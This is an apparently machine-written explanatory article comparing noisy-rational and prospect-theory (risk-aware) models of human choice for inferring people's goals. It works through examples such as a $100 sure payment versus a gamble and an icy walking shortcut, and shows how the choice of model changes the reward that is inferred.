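# Noisy-rational and risk-aware models of human choice in inferring what a person wants

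## Why inferring a goal requires a model of how people choose

Goal inference means working out what a person wants from what the person does. Economists use it to estimate how much people value their time or a new car. AI researchers work on it because a system that helps people needs goals, and hardly anyone could write down everything they care about. The usual evidence is people's choices, but an observer can infer a goal from them only by assuming something about how goals lead to choices. Many researchers assume noisy rationality, which means that people usually pick the option that is best for them on average and otherwise err at random. Others borrow from prospect theory, a psychological account of decisions under risk in which people also misjudge odds and weigh losses more heavily than gains, so that a worse option can be the one they are most likely to choose.

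### One walk, two goals

Suppose someone walks across town to a café that has already closed. Steinhardt and Evans, writing about goal inference for the AI Alignment Forum, point out that an observer who assumes the person knew it was closed will infer some other aim, such as going for a walk. An observer who allows that people often don't know opening hours will think the person wanted a drink. The two observers interpret the same walk differently because they hold different views of how a thirsty person behaves.

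A few terms make the disagreement exact. The *reward* of an outcome is a number standing for how good that outcome is for the person, and the *reward parameters*, written θ, are the unknown weights that fix it: here, how much the person cares about a drink and how much about exercise. A *behavioural model* is a rule that gives the probability of each choice for any given reward. The probability it gives to the choice that the observer actually saw, supposing some particular θ, is the *likelihood* of that θ. Bayes' rule then turns the observer's opinion before the choice into an opinion after it:

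P(θ | choice) = P(choice | θ) × P(θ) / P(choice)

Suppose the observer starts with even odds that the person wants a drink or a walk, and that someone who wants a walk would make this trip half the time. If people know the opening hours, someone who wants a drink would make the trip only by a slip, say one time in ten. Multiplying each starting probability by the chance of the trip gives 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for the drink and 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for the walk, so the probability that the person wants a drink falls to 0.05 / 0.30, or 17%. If people often do not know the hours, someone who wants a drink might make the trip eight times in ten, and the same calculation gives 0.40 / 0.65, or 62%.

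| Assumed behavioural model | Chance of the trip if the person wants a drink | Chance if they want a walk | Probability of "drink" after one trip | After three such trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People know opening hours | 0.1 | 0.5 | 17% | 1% |
| People often do not know them | 0.8 | 0.5 | 62% | 80% |

In the last column, the person walks to three different closed cafés on three days. The two observers' conclusions differ more with more data, because each observer interprets every new trip using the same assumption as before.

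A behavioural model must include the options a person really had, as well as what the person knew. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026) notes that, in studies of daily travel, an apparent preference for staying at home may reflect childcare or a lack of usable transport.

An observer cannot identify a person's reward just by finding one that fits their behaviour. Rawat and Rust (2026) show why in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Under the usual noisy-rational model, setting the reward of each action to the logarithm of how often the person takes it reproduces any behaviour perfectly, but the result is generally not the person's reward. To single out one reward, the analyst has to add a restriction that does not come from the data. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) gives the example of fixing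 the reward of one reference action in every situation.

### Demonstrations and comparisons

The evidence usually comes in one of two forms. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, the observer watches a person carry out a task and infers the reward from their behaviour, the reverse of ordinary reinforcement learning, which finds good behaviour for a given reward. The observer knows the possible situations (states), what the person can do in each (actions) and where each action leads, and has a record of the states and actions that occurred. For every candidate θ, the observer works out how someone with that reward would plan, finds the probability of each recorded action, and multiplies these probabilities to get the likelihood. This takes a lot of computation because the observer must solve a separate planning problem for each candidate.

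An early large test of the method used taxi routes. For *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) collected GPS traces from 25 Pittsburgh cab drivers over twelve weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles. They described each route by 22 counts, such as miles of interstate and number of hard left turns, and estimated a weight for each. On trips held back for testing, the model's most likely route matched at least 90% of the driven distance in 53% of cases. A model that predicted the fastest route did so in 43%. The method has since been used at a much larger scale. Rawat and Rust describe a Google Maps system with 360 million parameters, which its developers fitted to 110 million trips.

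In *preference learning*, the person instead compares two alternatives and says which is better. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) describes how this is commonly done in reinforcement learning from human feedback, a way of training AI systems on people's judgments. Each data point holds two stretches of behaviour and a choice between them. Developers fit a neural network that predicts such choices, then infer a reward function from it. The observer no longer has to guess which options the person had in mind, but still needs a behavioural model. If people favour A over B seven times in ten, for example, A may be slightly better and the judges careful, or much better and the judges careless.

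### Expected value, expected utility and "suboptimal"

The café example depended on what the person knew. When a choice involves risk, an observer can misread it even if the person knows the exact odds. *When Humans Aren't Optimal* (Kwon, Biyik and colleagues, 2020) opens with a choice between a certain $100 and an 80% chance of $130. The *expected value* of an option is the sum of its possible payoffs, each multiplied by its probability. The gamble's expected value is 0.8 × $130 = $104, but people tend to take the $100.

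*Expected utility* is the same sum with the money in each outcome replaced by the outcome's utility, meaning how desirable it is to the person. Utility need not be proportional to dollars. If it is the square root of the dollar amount, the sure $100 has a utility of 10 and the gamble has an expected utility of 0.8 × 11.4, or about 9.1, so taking the $100 is the better choice for that person.

An analyst can measure a person's utilities from their choices between lotteries. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of someone who likes Cardiff best as a holiday, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam. If this person is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a three-in-four chance of Cardiff and a one-in-four chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok has a utility of 0.75 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1. The zero point and the unit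 are arbitrary, so only the relative distances are meaningful. The measurement assumes that the person evaluates lotteries by expected utility, which is itself a model of how people choose.

A *suboptimal choice* has lower expected reward than an available alternative, so whether a choice is suboptimal depends on the reward used to judge it. Taking the $100 is suboptimal if reward is dollars but optimal if reward is the square root of dollars. When Kwon and colleagues call the cautious choice suboptimal, they judge it by dollars. An observer who does not yet know a person's reward therefore cannot start by identifying which of their choices are mistakes.

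### Where the two assumptions come from

The noisy-rational model descends from theories of random choice. In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce proposed that the ratio between the chances of picking two options does not depend on which other options are available. Each option then has a fixed weight, and its chance of being chosen is proportional to that weight. In 1973 the economist Daniel McFadden derived a formula of this kind by assuming that people always choose the best option but an observer cannot see everything that makes it best, so their choices look random. If the unseen part follows one mathematically convenient distribution, the weight of each option grows exponentially with its reward, a pattern that machine-learning researchers call the *softmax*. John Rust extended the formula to sequences of decisions in 1987.

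In machine learning, Ng and Russell first looked for a reward under which the demonstrated behaviour beat every alternative by a clear margin, which suits a demonstrator who makes no mistakes better than a real one. In 2007, Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir used a softmax likelihood in Bayes' rule. A year later, Ziebart and colleagues derived their version from the principle of maximum entropy. Of all the probability distributions over routes that match the average features of the observed trips, they chose the one that assumes nothing further. Routes with equal reward then have equal probability, and probability rises exponentially with reward. The softmax formula doesn't specify whether the noise applies to each turn or to the whole route. Suppose three equally good routes lead from A to B and two of them share their first turn. Noise at each turn gives the separate route a probability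 of 50% and the other two 25% each, whereas the maximum-entropy model gives each route a third.

Two details of this history matter for choices under risk. First, the 2008 derivation assumed that chance in the outcomes of actions has little effect on behaviour, which is reasonable for a road map. According to Rawat and Rust, this original version leans towards risk-seeking where outcomes are uncertain, and a 2010 revision by Brian Ziebart and others removed the bias. Second, McFadden treats the noise as considerations that the observer cannot see, while Ramachandran and Amir treat it as error. Nearly identical formulas fit both readings, so a system that corrects its user's "errors" needs to establish which one applies.

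Prospect theory began with evidence against expected utility as a description of how people choose. The French economist Maurice Allais had drawn attention to one conflicting pattern in 1953. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017) illustrates it with a draw from 100 numbered tickets. Many people prefer $2,400 for certain to a gamble that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on 66 and nothing on one. But when offered either $2,500 on 33 tickets or $2,400 on 34, with nothing otherwise, the same people choose the $2,500 gamble. If the utility of nothing is zero, the first preference requires 0.34 × u($2,400) to exceed 0.33 × u($2,500) and the second requires the reverse, so no utility function allows both. The entry also reports a 1974 experiment in which 17 of 29 subjects showed the pattern.

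*Prospect Theory* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1979) offered an alternative account of how people decide under risk. *Advances in Prospect Theory* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1992) revised it into cumulative prospect theory, which covers gambles with any number of outcomes and allows for people distorting probabilities differently for gains and for losses. Outcomes count as gains or losses relative to a reference point. Many who accept the theory as a description of what people do still hold that people ought to maximise expected utility. Kwon and colleagues brought the theory to robotics, where they say the noisy-rational model had stayed popular because it is simple. They compared the two models in a driving survey and a cup-stacking task.

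### Predicting, inferring and acting

A behavioural model can serve three purposes, and a model that serves one well may fail at another. Prediction is the least demanding. A self-driving car waiting to turn left must predict whether an oncoming driver will stop at a yellow light. The driver's reasons do not matter as long as the prediction is right, so a good record of how drivers behave at yellow lights might be enough, without a reward function.

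Records of past choices fail to predict new ones once conditions change, which is one reason to infer goals. Denmark has long taxed new cars heavily, and the tax has varied so little that past data could not show what a lower one would do. Rawat and Rust describe how Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues estimated what Danish car buyers value, then computed how buyers would respond to other taxes. The estimates suggested that lowering the tax on new cars and raising the tax on fuel would leave most citizens better off and cut carbon emissions.

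A model can predict a person's behavior well and still infer the wrong goal. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve something important on day 100. A model that infers that the person enjoys boring tasks predicts 99% of the days correctly. It could easily score higher than a model that has the right goal but gets some detail of the plan slightly wrong. The first model's mistake becomes apparent only when a shortcut is available and the person takes it.

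Acting on someone's behalf takes more than predicting their choices. Steinhardt and Evans describe Bob, a long-term smoker who would go on smoking even if a completely effective treatment existed. The theory that Bob values smoking predicts his behaviour in a wide range of circumstances, including hypothetical ones, but they would still expect a good assistant not to hand him cigarettes at odd moments. Some writers suggest relying on the choices people make after careful reflection, though Steinhardt and Evans consider turning that into a safe and workable algorithm an open problem. The $100 choice is a mild case of the same difficulty. A risk-aware model may correctly predict that a person will take the sure money, but the system that manages their savings must still decide whether to take it for them.

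Choosing between the two assumptions therefore takes several steps, and their order matters. The first is to write down both models and see which choices each can represent. The next is to run a single choice through both and compare the inferred goals. After that comes checking which model predicts people better and, if the evidence favours the risk-aware model, choosing its form and parameters. One can then try to separate what a person values from how they treat risk, and estimate how much harm a wrong model would do, both in general and in the human feedback that trains language models. How a system should act on the inferred goal depends on all of these steps.

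## The two models and the choices each can represent

Both models assign each option a number, then use a softmax to turn those numbers into choice probabilities. They differ in how they calculate the numbers.

### The noisy-rational formula

In the noisy-rational model, the number is expected reward. Suppose option a can lead to several outcomes, with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, and that the rewards of these outcomes are x₁, x₂ and so on. The expected reward of the option and the probability that the person chooses it are then

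R(a) = p₁x₁ + p₂x₂ + …

P(a) = exp(β × R(a)) / [sum of exp(β × R(b)) over every available option b]

The *rationality coefficient* β sets how reliably the person picks the better option. In the earlier choice between $100 for sure and an 80% chance of $130, with reward measured in dollars, the gamble is better because its expected reward is $104. At β = 0 the person takes the gamble half the time. The probability rises to 60% at β = 0.1, 88% at β = 0.5 and 98% at β = 1, and approaches 100% as β increases further. If the observer measured reward in cents, every β would have to be a hundred times smaller to give the same probabilities, so a β estimated in one study cannot be reused in another without accounting for the units of reward.

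The formula also covers behaviour that doesn't look like a choice. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, apply it to someone who switches off a robot. The person could either let the robot carry on or make it stop where it was, so under the formula, switching it off is evidence that stopping had the higher reward.

Jeon and colleagues derive the exponential form by assuming that a person settles for "good enough". If the observer knows only that the person's choices fall short of the best reward by ε on average, the maximum-entropy principle described earlier leads to the softmax, and a larger ε means a smaller β. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) mentions another justification, in which people must spend energy to find out which option is best.

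### Occasional errors and consistent preferences

Under this formula a worse option is never more likely than a better one. When we divide the probabilities of two options, the sum at the bottom cancels:

P(a) / P(b) = exp(β × (R(a) − R(b)))

If R(a) ≥ R(b) and β ≥ 0, the exponent is zero or more, so the ratio is at least 1 and P(a) ≥ P(b).

Suppose someone takes the sure $100 in eight out of ten such choices. Any positive β makes the gamble the more likely choice, and raising β makes the fit worse. The best-fitting nonnegative value is β = 0, which predicts that the person is equally likely to choose either option. A negative β would fit these ten choices, but it would also imply that the person usually prefers $100 to $130 when both are certain.

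The noisy-rational model can represent a person who often makes errors, but not one who picks a particular option more often than a better one. At β = 0.1, it predicts that the person will take the option with the lower expected reward 40% of the time. With more options, errors can even outnumber correct choices. If one option has a reward of 1 and nine others have a reward of 0, then at β = 1 the person picks the best one only 23% of the time, but picks each of the others just 8.5% of the time. Kwon and colleagues therefore overstate the model's limits when they conclude that it is "impossible to model suboptimal humans" with it. In a post for the Stanford AI Lab, the same researchers say more carefully that a suboptimal action is never the most likely one, whatever the coefficient.

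The errors in this model are also independent of each other. Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, give the example of a person who walks to work by route A four days in a row, although route B is shorter. If the observer already knows the reward, the noisy-rational model treats these as four separate errors and still predicts route B on the fifth day. Laidlaw and Dragan instead apply the softmax to whole *policies*, which are rules for what to do in every situation. Four days on route A are then evidence that the person's policy includes route A, so the model predicts route A again. Before the first day, however, this model also treats better policies as more likely. It can predict a habit only after the person has shown it, whereas a risk-aware model specifies in advance which worse options people will tend to choose.

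Another possible fix is to keep the noisy-rational model and tune β. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) tested this on simulated people with various systematic biases, comparing a fixed β of 1, a fitted β and a perfect model of each bias. Fitting β helped, but it could not always make up for a wrong model of the bias. The ordering result partly explains this, because β controls how strongly the person favours the better option but cannot change which option that is.

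### The risk-aware formula

The risk-aware model replaces expected reward with an option's value under cumulative prospect theory, which first expresses each outcome as a gain or loss from a reference point. Kwon and colleagues set the reference point at zero. In *Risk-Aware Preference Learning for Stochastic Outcomes* (2026), a study of robots that move among pedestrians, Tung, Wu and colleagues subtract it from each reward as a separate term in the formula.

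The *value function* then turns each gain or loss x into a felt value:

v(x) = x^α if x is zero or a gain

v(x) = −λ × (−x)^η if x is a loss

Next comes *probability weighting*. For gains, the curve is

w⁺(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

and the curve for losses, w⁻, is the same with δ in place of γ. Tversky and Kahneman chose this form partly because it has a single parameter and still overweights small probabilities while underweighting large ones.

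The model ranks the outcomes and applies these curves to cumulative probabilities rather than to the probability of each outcome. The *decision weight* π of a gain is w⁺ of the chance of doing at least that well, minus w⁺ of the chance of doing strictly better. For a loss, it is w⁻ of the chance of doing at least that badly, minus w⁻ of the chance of doing strictly worse. Suppose a lottery pays $200 with probability 10%, $100 with probability 30% and otherwise nothing. With γ = 0.61, the weight of the $200 is w⁺(0.1) = 0.186. The weight of the $100 is w⁺(0.4) − w⁺(0.1) = 0.184, and the remaining 0.630 goes to winning nothing. The $100 gets slightly less weight than the $200 even though it is three times as likely.

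Finally, the model multiplies each felt value by its decision weight, adds up the results and puts the total through the softmax:

V(a) = π₁v(x₁) + π₂v(x₂) + …

P(a) = exp(β × V(a)) / [sum of exp(β × V(b)) over every available option b]

Kwon and colleagues write θ for the rationality coefficient and β for the exponent η, so their formulas look different from these.

The table shows what each parameter does at Tversky and Kahneman's median estimates, which come from 25 graduate students and may not fit other people.

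| Parameter | What it controls | Median estimate | Effect at that value |
|---|---|---|---|
| α | How quickly extra gains lose their impact | 0.88 | A gain of $200 feels 1.84 times as good as one of $100 |
| η | The same for losses | 0.88 | A loss of $200 feels 1.84 times as bad as one of $100 |
| λ | Loss aversion | 2.25 | A loss of $100 feels 2.25 times as bad as a gain of $100 feels good |
| γ | Distortion of the chances of gains | 0.61 | 5% counts as 13%, and 80% as 61% |
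| δ | Distortion of the chances of losses | 0.69 | 5% counts as 11%, and 80% as 67% |

The ranking step prevents a problem that arises when a lottery has many outcomes. The original 1979 theory had no such step and weighted each probability separately. A ticket might pay one of the twenty whole-dollar amounts from $80 to $99, each with a 5% chance. If each 5% counts as 13%, the weights add up to about 2.6, and the ticket looks far better than $100 for sure, even though it always pays less. Kahneman and Tversky had to assume that people discard such obviously inferior options before they start weighing. With ranked outcomes, the weights of a lottery that has only gains add up to 1, so the problem doesn't arise.

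More generally, the 1992 theory satisfies *stochastic dominance*, meaning that it gives one option a higher value than another if the first offers at least as good a chance of reaching every level of reward and a better chance of reaching some. This limits which mistakes the risk-aware model can represent. It can describe a person who usually turns down the option with the higher expected reward, but not one who usually chooses an 80% chance of $100 over an 80% chance of $130. The ordering proof also holds with V in place of R, so the model can represent that choice only as an occasional error.

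Kwon and colleagues' version differs from Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 formula only for options that mix gains and losses. The 1992 formula lets the decision weights for these options add up to more or less than 1. Kwon and colleagues rescale them to add up to exactly 1, which can break stochastic dominance by giving a worse option a higher value. For example, an even chance of gaining $100 or one cent has a value of 24.2 at the median parameters. If the cent becomes a loss, the value drops very slightly under the 1992 formula. But the weights now add up to only 0.87, and rescaling them raises the value to 27.7. It is probably better not to rescale the weights when implementing the model for options with both gains and losses.

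The noisy-rational model is a special case of the risk-aware one. When α, η and λ are 1, the value function returns x unchanged for both gains and losses. When γ and δ are also 1, the weighting formula becomes p / (p + 1 − p), which is simply p. Each outcome's decision weight is then the chance of doing at least that well minus the chance of doing better, which is the outcome's probability. V(a) is therefore the expected reward minus the reference point. The reference point is the same for every option, so subtracting it doesn't change the softmax probabilities, which are exactly those of the noisy-rational model. The best-fitting risk-aware model therefore always matches past choices at least as well as the best-fitting noisy-rational model, though its extra parameters may also fit noise.

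### $100 for sure or an 80% chance of $130

With Tversky and Kahneman's parameters and a reference point of zero, the sure $100 has a felt value of 100^0.88, or about 57.5. The $130 prize has a felt value of 130^0.88, or about 72.5. Its 80% chance counts as 0.607, so the gamble is worth 0.607 × 72.5, or about 44.0. The remaining 20% chance pays nothing, so it adds no value.

| | $100 for sure | 80% chance of $130 |
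|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 100 | 104 |
| Prospect value | 57.5 | 44.0 |
| Probability of choice, noisy-rational, β = 0.1 | 40% | 60% |
| Probability of choice, risk-aware, β = 0.1 | 79% | 21% |

Both rows of probabilities use the same β only for illustration, since one model applies it to dollars and the other to felt value.

Almost all of the reversal comes from the probability weighting. If we keep α at 0.88 but leave the 80% undistorted, the gamble is worth 58.0, still slightly more than the sure money at 57.5. The gamble is worth only $79, against a sure $100, if we distort the probability but not the dollar amounts. The exact shape of the weighting curve matters less here. Tung and colleagues use an alternative, exp(−(−ln p)^γ), under which 80% is weighted as 67% with the same γ. This raises the gamble's value to 48.6, still well below 57.5.

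In the risk-aware model, the gamble has a felt value of 44.0, the same as a certain payment of about $74. That payment is the gamble's *cash equivalent*. Both models make the gamble the more likely choice when the sure amount is below $74, and the sure money the more likely choice when it is above $104. Between those amounts, including at $100, the models disagree about which choice is more likely.

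The risk-aware model does not always predict caution. These are the cash equivalents it gives, with the same parameters, for four simple prospects:

| Prospect | Expected value | Cash equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 95% chance of winning $100 | $95 | $77 |
| 5% chance of winning $100 | $5 | $10 |
| 95% chance of losing $100 | −$95 | −$83 |
| 5% chance of losing $100 | −$5 | −$8 |

A person with these parameters would take a sure $85 over a 95% chance of $100, but would pay $8 for a lottery ticket worth $5 on average. The same person would risk a nearly certain loss of $100 rather than pay $90 to avoid it, but would pay $7 to insure against a 5% chance of that loss. Tversky and Kahneman call this the fourfold pattern of risk attitudes, and 22 of their 25 participants showed the full pattern. In each of these four cases, the noisy-rational model, with reward in dollars, assigns the higher probability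 to the option the person would reject.

### Expected utility as a middle position

A simpler way to represent a preference for the sure $100 is to apply the softmax to expected utility, using a concave utility function, which rises more slowly as the amount of money grows. This is the noisy-rational model with a curved reward. The ordering proof still holds, but the model now ranks options by expected utility, so an option with a lower dollar average can be the most likely choice. With a power function x^α, the sure $100 is the most likely choice when α is below about 0.85. The square root used earlier has α = 0.5, well below that threshold.

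Tung and colleagues compare prospect theory with a model they call "expected utility." That model uses a plain average of reward, so it is the noisy-rational model as defined here.

A person with a concave utility never prefers a gamble to its expected value in cash, so they would not usually pay $8 for a 5% chance of $100. A convex utility could explain that purchase, but by itself it would also make the person seek risk on the 95% chance. Neither utility can explain the Allais pattern described earlier.

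Small bets that mix gains and losses cause another problem. Economists usually apply utility to a person's total wealth, and even a strongly curved utility function is almost straight over small changes in that wealth. The square root favours the sure $100 if we apply it to the winnings alone, but it favours the gamble if we apply it to the total wealth of someone with $50,000 in the bank. The curve would have to bend extremely fast to make people with savings cautious about small bets.

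In *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* (2000), the economist Matthew Rabin calculated how fast the utility of an extra dollar must fall to explain why people refuse small bets. If someone would refuse an even chance of winning $11 or losing $10, whatever their wealth, the utility of an extra dollar must fall by at least an eleventh with every $21 of added wealth. After $1,000, it is only about 1% of what it was. That person would also refuse any even bet that risked $100, however large the possible prize, which hardly anyone would do.

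Loss aversion explains the refusal without the absurd consequence that the person would also turn down a chance at a fortune. At Tversky and Kahneman's parameters, the bet to win $11 or lose $10 has a value of about −4.3, so refusing it is the more likely choice. Probability weighting could also explain the refusal. To find out which was responsible, Bleichrodt, Doctor and colleagues (2020), in *Resolving Rabin's paradox*, measured how each participant distorted probabilities and then offered a version of the bet with the odds improved just enough to cancel the distortion. They concluded that loss aversion around a reference point was the only cause, with no contribution from probability weighting or the curvature of utility.

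| Pattern of choice | Noisy-rational, reward in dollars | Softmax over concave expected utility | Risk-aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occasional errors of any kind | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Usually takes $100 over an 80% chance of $130 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Usually pays $8 for a 5% chance of $100 | No | No | Yes |
| Usually refuses to risk $10 for an even chance of $11 | No | Only with absurd results for larger bets | Yes |
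| Usually takes $100 over $130, both certain | No | No | No |

Expected utility can still be a sensible choice where all outcomes are gains and none of the probabilities is extreme, and it needs only one parameter besides β. But the two parameters interact awkwardly, which Keffert and Schweizer (2024), in *Stochastic Monotonicity and Random Utility Models*, trace to the size of the utility numbers. Economists often use the utility x^(1−c) / (1−c), where a larger c means more risk aversion. As c grows, the utilities of all outcomes above $1 shrink towards zero, and so do the differences between them. For example, if a person chooses between $8 for sure and an even chance of $4 or $12, with β fixed at 10, the probability of taking the sure $8 is 87% at c = 0.5, but it falls to 60% at c = 2 and 50% at c = 5, where the most risk-averse person is choosing at random.

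Letting each person have their own β does not fully solve this. Sung and Wincelberg (2026), in *Risk Aversion Reversals*, describe two people, Anne and Bob, whose choices make Anne look more risk-averse and less noisy. When they choose between $14 for sure and an even chance of $6 or $22, the fitted model predicts that Anne takes the safe option 64% of the time and Bob 63%. When all the amounts are tripled, the same model predicts 68% for Anne and 77% for Bob. Sung and Wincelberg prove that, with the most common utility functions, some pair of options always produces such a reversal, however noisy each person's choices are. They recommend other utility functions that avoid it.

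Keffert and Schweizer think this standard is too strict. Suppose two gambles have the same worst outcome and differ only in the risk around their best outcomes. An extremely risk-averse person cares about little except the worst outcome and so is nearly indifferent, while a moderately cautious person has a clear preference and can reasonably choose the safer gamble more reliably. This seems right for such pairs, but it doesn't justify the drift towards random choice when one option is a sure $8.

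The risk-aware model has the same weakness because it also applies a softmax to curved values. In the $100 choice, lowering α from 0.88 to 0.5 should make a person more cautious, but at β = 0.1 the probability of taking the sure money falls from 79% to 58%, because the gap between the two values shrinks from 13.5 to 3.1. One remedy is to convert each option to its cash equivalent before applying the softmax, which Keffert and Schweizer defend for choices between a sure amount and a gamble under expected utility. With this change, lowering α makes the sure money more likely to be chosen, because the gamble's cash equivalent falls from $74 to $48 and the sure $100's lead grows from $26 to $52.

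## A worked example: one choice, two inferred goals

Suppose an assistant plans walking routes for someone who can get to work by their usual route or by an icy shortcut. The shortcut saves 10 minutes on 95% of trips. On the other 5% they fall, which is as bad for them as losing c minutes. The assistant measures reward in minutes and counts the usual route as 0, so c is the only reward parameter it has to infer. The person knows the odds and takes each route about half the time.

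In both models, for any positive β, an even split means the two options have equal value. The assistant therefore has to find the c at which the shortcut is worth 0.

### How bad is a fall?

In the noisy-rational model, this takes one line of arithmetic:

0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × c = 0, so c = 9.5 / 0.05 = 190

The assistant concludes that a fall is as bad for this person as losing more than three hours.

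The risk-aware model, with Tversky and Kahneman's median parameters and the usual route as the reference point, needs a few more steps. The 10 minutes are a gain, with a felt value of 10^0.88 = 7.59. The fall is a loss, with a felt value of −2.25 × c^0.88. The weighting curves turn the two probabilities into decision weights:

w⁺(0.95) = 0.95^0.61 / (0.95^0.61 + 0.05^0.61)^(1/0.61) = 0.969 / 1.222 = 0.793

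w⁻(0.05) = 0.05^0.69 / (0.05^0.69 + 0.95^0.69)^(1/0.69) = 0.1266 / 1.1357 = 0.1114

Setting the value of the shortcut to zero then gives

0.793 × 7.59 − 0.1114 × 2.25 × c^0.88 = 0

6.02 = 0.251 × c^0.88

c^0.88 = 24.0, so c = 24.0^(1/0.88) = 37

On this reading, a fall is about as bad as losing 37 minutes. The two weights add up to 0.905, but Kwon and colleagues' rescaling would divide both by the same number and leave c unchanged.

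Adding the parts of the risk-aware model one at a time shows where the difference comes from:

| What the model includes | Condition for indifference | Inferred c |
|---|---|---|
| No risk attitude | 9.5 = 0.05 × c | 190 |
| Loss aversion | 9.5 = 0.1125 × c | 84 |
| Also overweights the 5% chance | 9.5 = 0.251 × c | 38 |
| Also underweights the 95% chance | 7.93 = 0.251 × c | 32 |
| Also curves the value function | 6.02 = 0.251 × c^0.88 | 37 |

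Loss aversion and overweighting of the 5% chance each cut the inferred harm by more than half. The curvature raises it slightly, because a loss twice as large feels less than twice as bad. Every row perfectly fits the person's even split between the routes, so this behaviour gives no reason to prefer one row to another.

### Updating on a single trip

An assistant will seldom know that someone is exactly indifferent. More often it has to update on one or two observed choices. Suppose it starts with even odds that c is 50 or 250, sets β to 0.5, and sees the person take the usual route once.

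| | If c = 50 | If c = 250 |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the shortcut, noisy-rational | 9.5 − 2.5 = 7 | 9.5 − 12.5 = −3 |
| Probability of the usual route | 1 / (1 + e^3.5) = 0.029 | 1 / (1 + e^−1.5) = 0.818 |
| Value of the shortcut, risk-aware | 6.02 − 7.84 = −1.82 | 6.02 − 32.31 = −26.3 |
| Probability of the usual route | 1 / (1 + e^−0.91) = 0.713 | almost 1 |

The starting odds are even, so they cancel in Bayes' rule. The noisy-rational model gives c = 250 a probability of 0.818 / (0.818 + 0.029), or 97%. The risk-aware model gives it 1 / (1 + 0.713), or 58%.

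In the noisy-rational model, someone with c = 50 would hardly ever turn down the shortcut, so a single refusal is strong evidence for the larger harm. In the risk-aware model, people of both kinds usually turn it down, so the assistant learns little from a refusal.

The gap between the two models widens as β rises, that is, as the assistant assumes people choose more reliably. At β = 0.1, the probability of c = 250 is about 63% under both models, because the choices of such an erratic person reveal little. At β = 1, the probabilities are 99.9% and 54%.

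As with the closed cafés, more data makes the disagreement worse. Suppose the person really has c = 50 and the standard risk attitudes, and takes the usual route on seven trips out of ten, close to the 71% that the risk-aware model predicts. With β still at 0.5, the noisy-rational assistant is now more than 99.9999% sure that c is 250. The risk-aware assistant is even surer that c is 50, because its model predicts that someone with c = 250 would almost never take the shortcut, and this person took it three times.

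### A 20-minute detour

Suppose that after a hard frost, the only direct way to work carries a 30% chance of the same fall for the person who splits their trips evenly. A 20-minute detour avoids the ice. The noisy-rational assistant calculates the expected harm of the direct way as 0.3 × 190 = 57 minutes, well above the 20 minutes for the detour, so it takes the detour. The risk-aware assistant calculates 0.3 × 37 ≈ 11 minutes, so it takes the direct way.

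If the person has c = 37 and the standard risk attitudes, they would also go direct. A 30% chance of a loss has a decision weight of 0.328, so the direct way has a value of −2.25 × 0.328 × 24.0 = −17.7. Losing 20 minutes for certain has a value of −2.25 × 20^0.88 = −31.4, which is much worse. This person would accept a detour of at most about 10 minutes, while the noisy-rational assistant would accept one of up to 57 minutes.

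The risk-aware assistant used the person's risk attitudes to infer c but then multiplied by the plain 30%. Whether an assistant should copy those attitudes when it acts is a separate question, but doing so would not change the decision here.

### How the reward absorbs the risk attitude

The noisy-rational model has no parameter for this person's loss aversion or distorted odds. The assistant can adjust only β and c, and β doesn't affect which option is better, so the assistant attributes all of the person's caution to c. Similarly, Tung and colleagues expect that when robots learn from people's judgments of uncertain outcomes, the learned reward will mix up what people value with how they treat uncertainty. A later section covers experiments that measure the resulting error.

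The inflated c works at the odds where the assistant learned it. We can test it at other odds by changing the chance of a fall on the shortcut and calculating how much time the shortcut must then save to be worth taking.

| Chance of a fall | Saving needed, noisy-rational assistant (c = 190) | Saving needed, the person (c = 37, standard risk attitudes) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.9 minutes | 2.6 minutes |
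| 5% | 10 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 30% | 81 minutes | 53 minutes |

The assistant is far more cautious than the person when the risk is 30%, but less cautious when it is 1%, where it would send them over the ice to save two minutes when they would rather not go. People with these parameters overweight a 1% chance by a factor of four but a 30% chance by only about a tenth, and no single value of c can reproduce both.

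The error appears even if the odds stay the same. The even split came from weighing a possible loss against a possible gain, where loss aversion matters. When the person chooses between a detour and a risk of falling, both options are losses, so λ multiplies both and cancels out. To avoid a 5% chance of a fall, the noisy-rational assistant would accept a detour of up to 9.5 minutes, while the person would accept only about three.

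Treating a person's caution as part of their reward also leads to bad predictions when the stakes change. *Risk Aversion and Expected-Utility Theory* shows that a utility function that explains why someone refuses small bets can predict absurd refusals of large ones.

Lazzati and Metelli (2024), in *Learning Utilities from Demonstrations in Markov Decision Processes*, propose representing a person's task with a reward and their attitude to risk with a separate utility function. When choices have certain outcomes, the utility function doesn't affect what the person does, so an observer who sees only such choices learns nothing about the person's attitude to risk.

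Separating the two does not guarantee good predictions. Lazzati and Metelli prove that two utility functions can both fit everything a person does in one setting, yet imply entirely different behaviour once the probabilities change, even if the observer already knows the reward. The same can happen when the rewards change. The proofs don't show how common such cases are, but the route example contains one. In the earlier table, the row with c = 84 and loss aversion alone fits the even split as well as the full risk-aware model does. It implies that the person would accept a detour of up to 25 minutes to avoid a 30% chance of falling, so they would take the 20-minute one.

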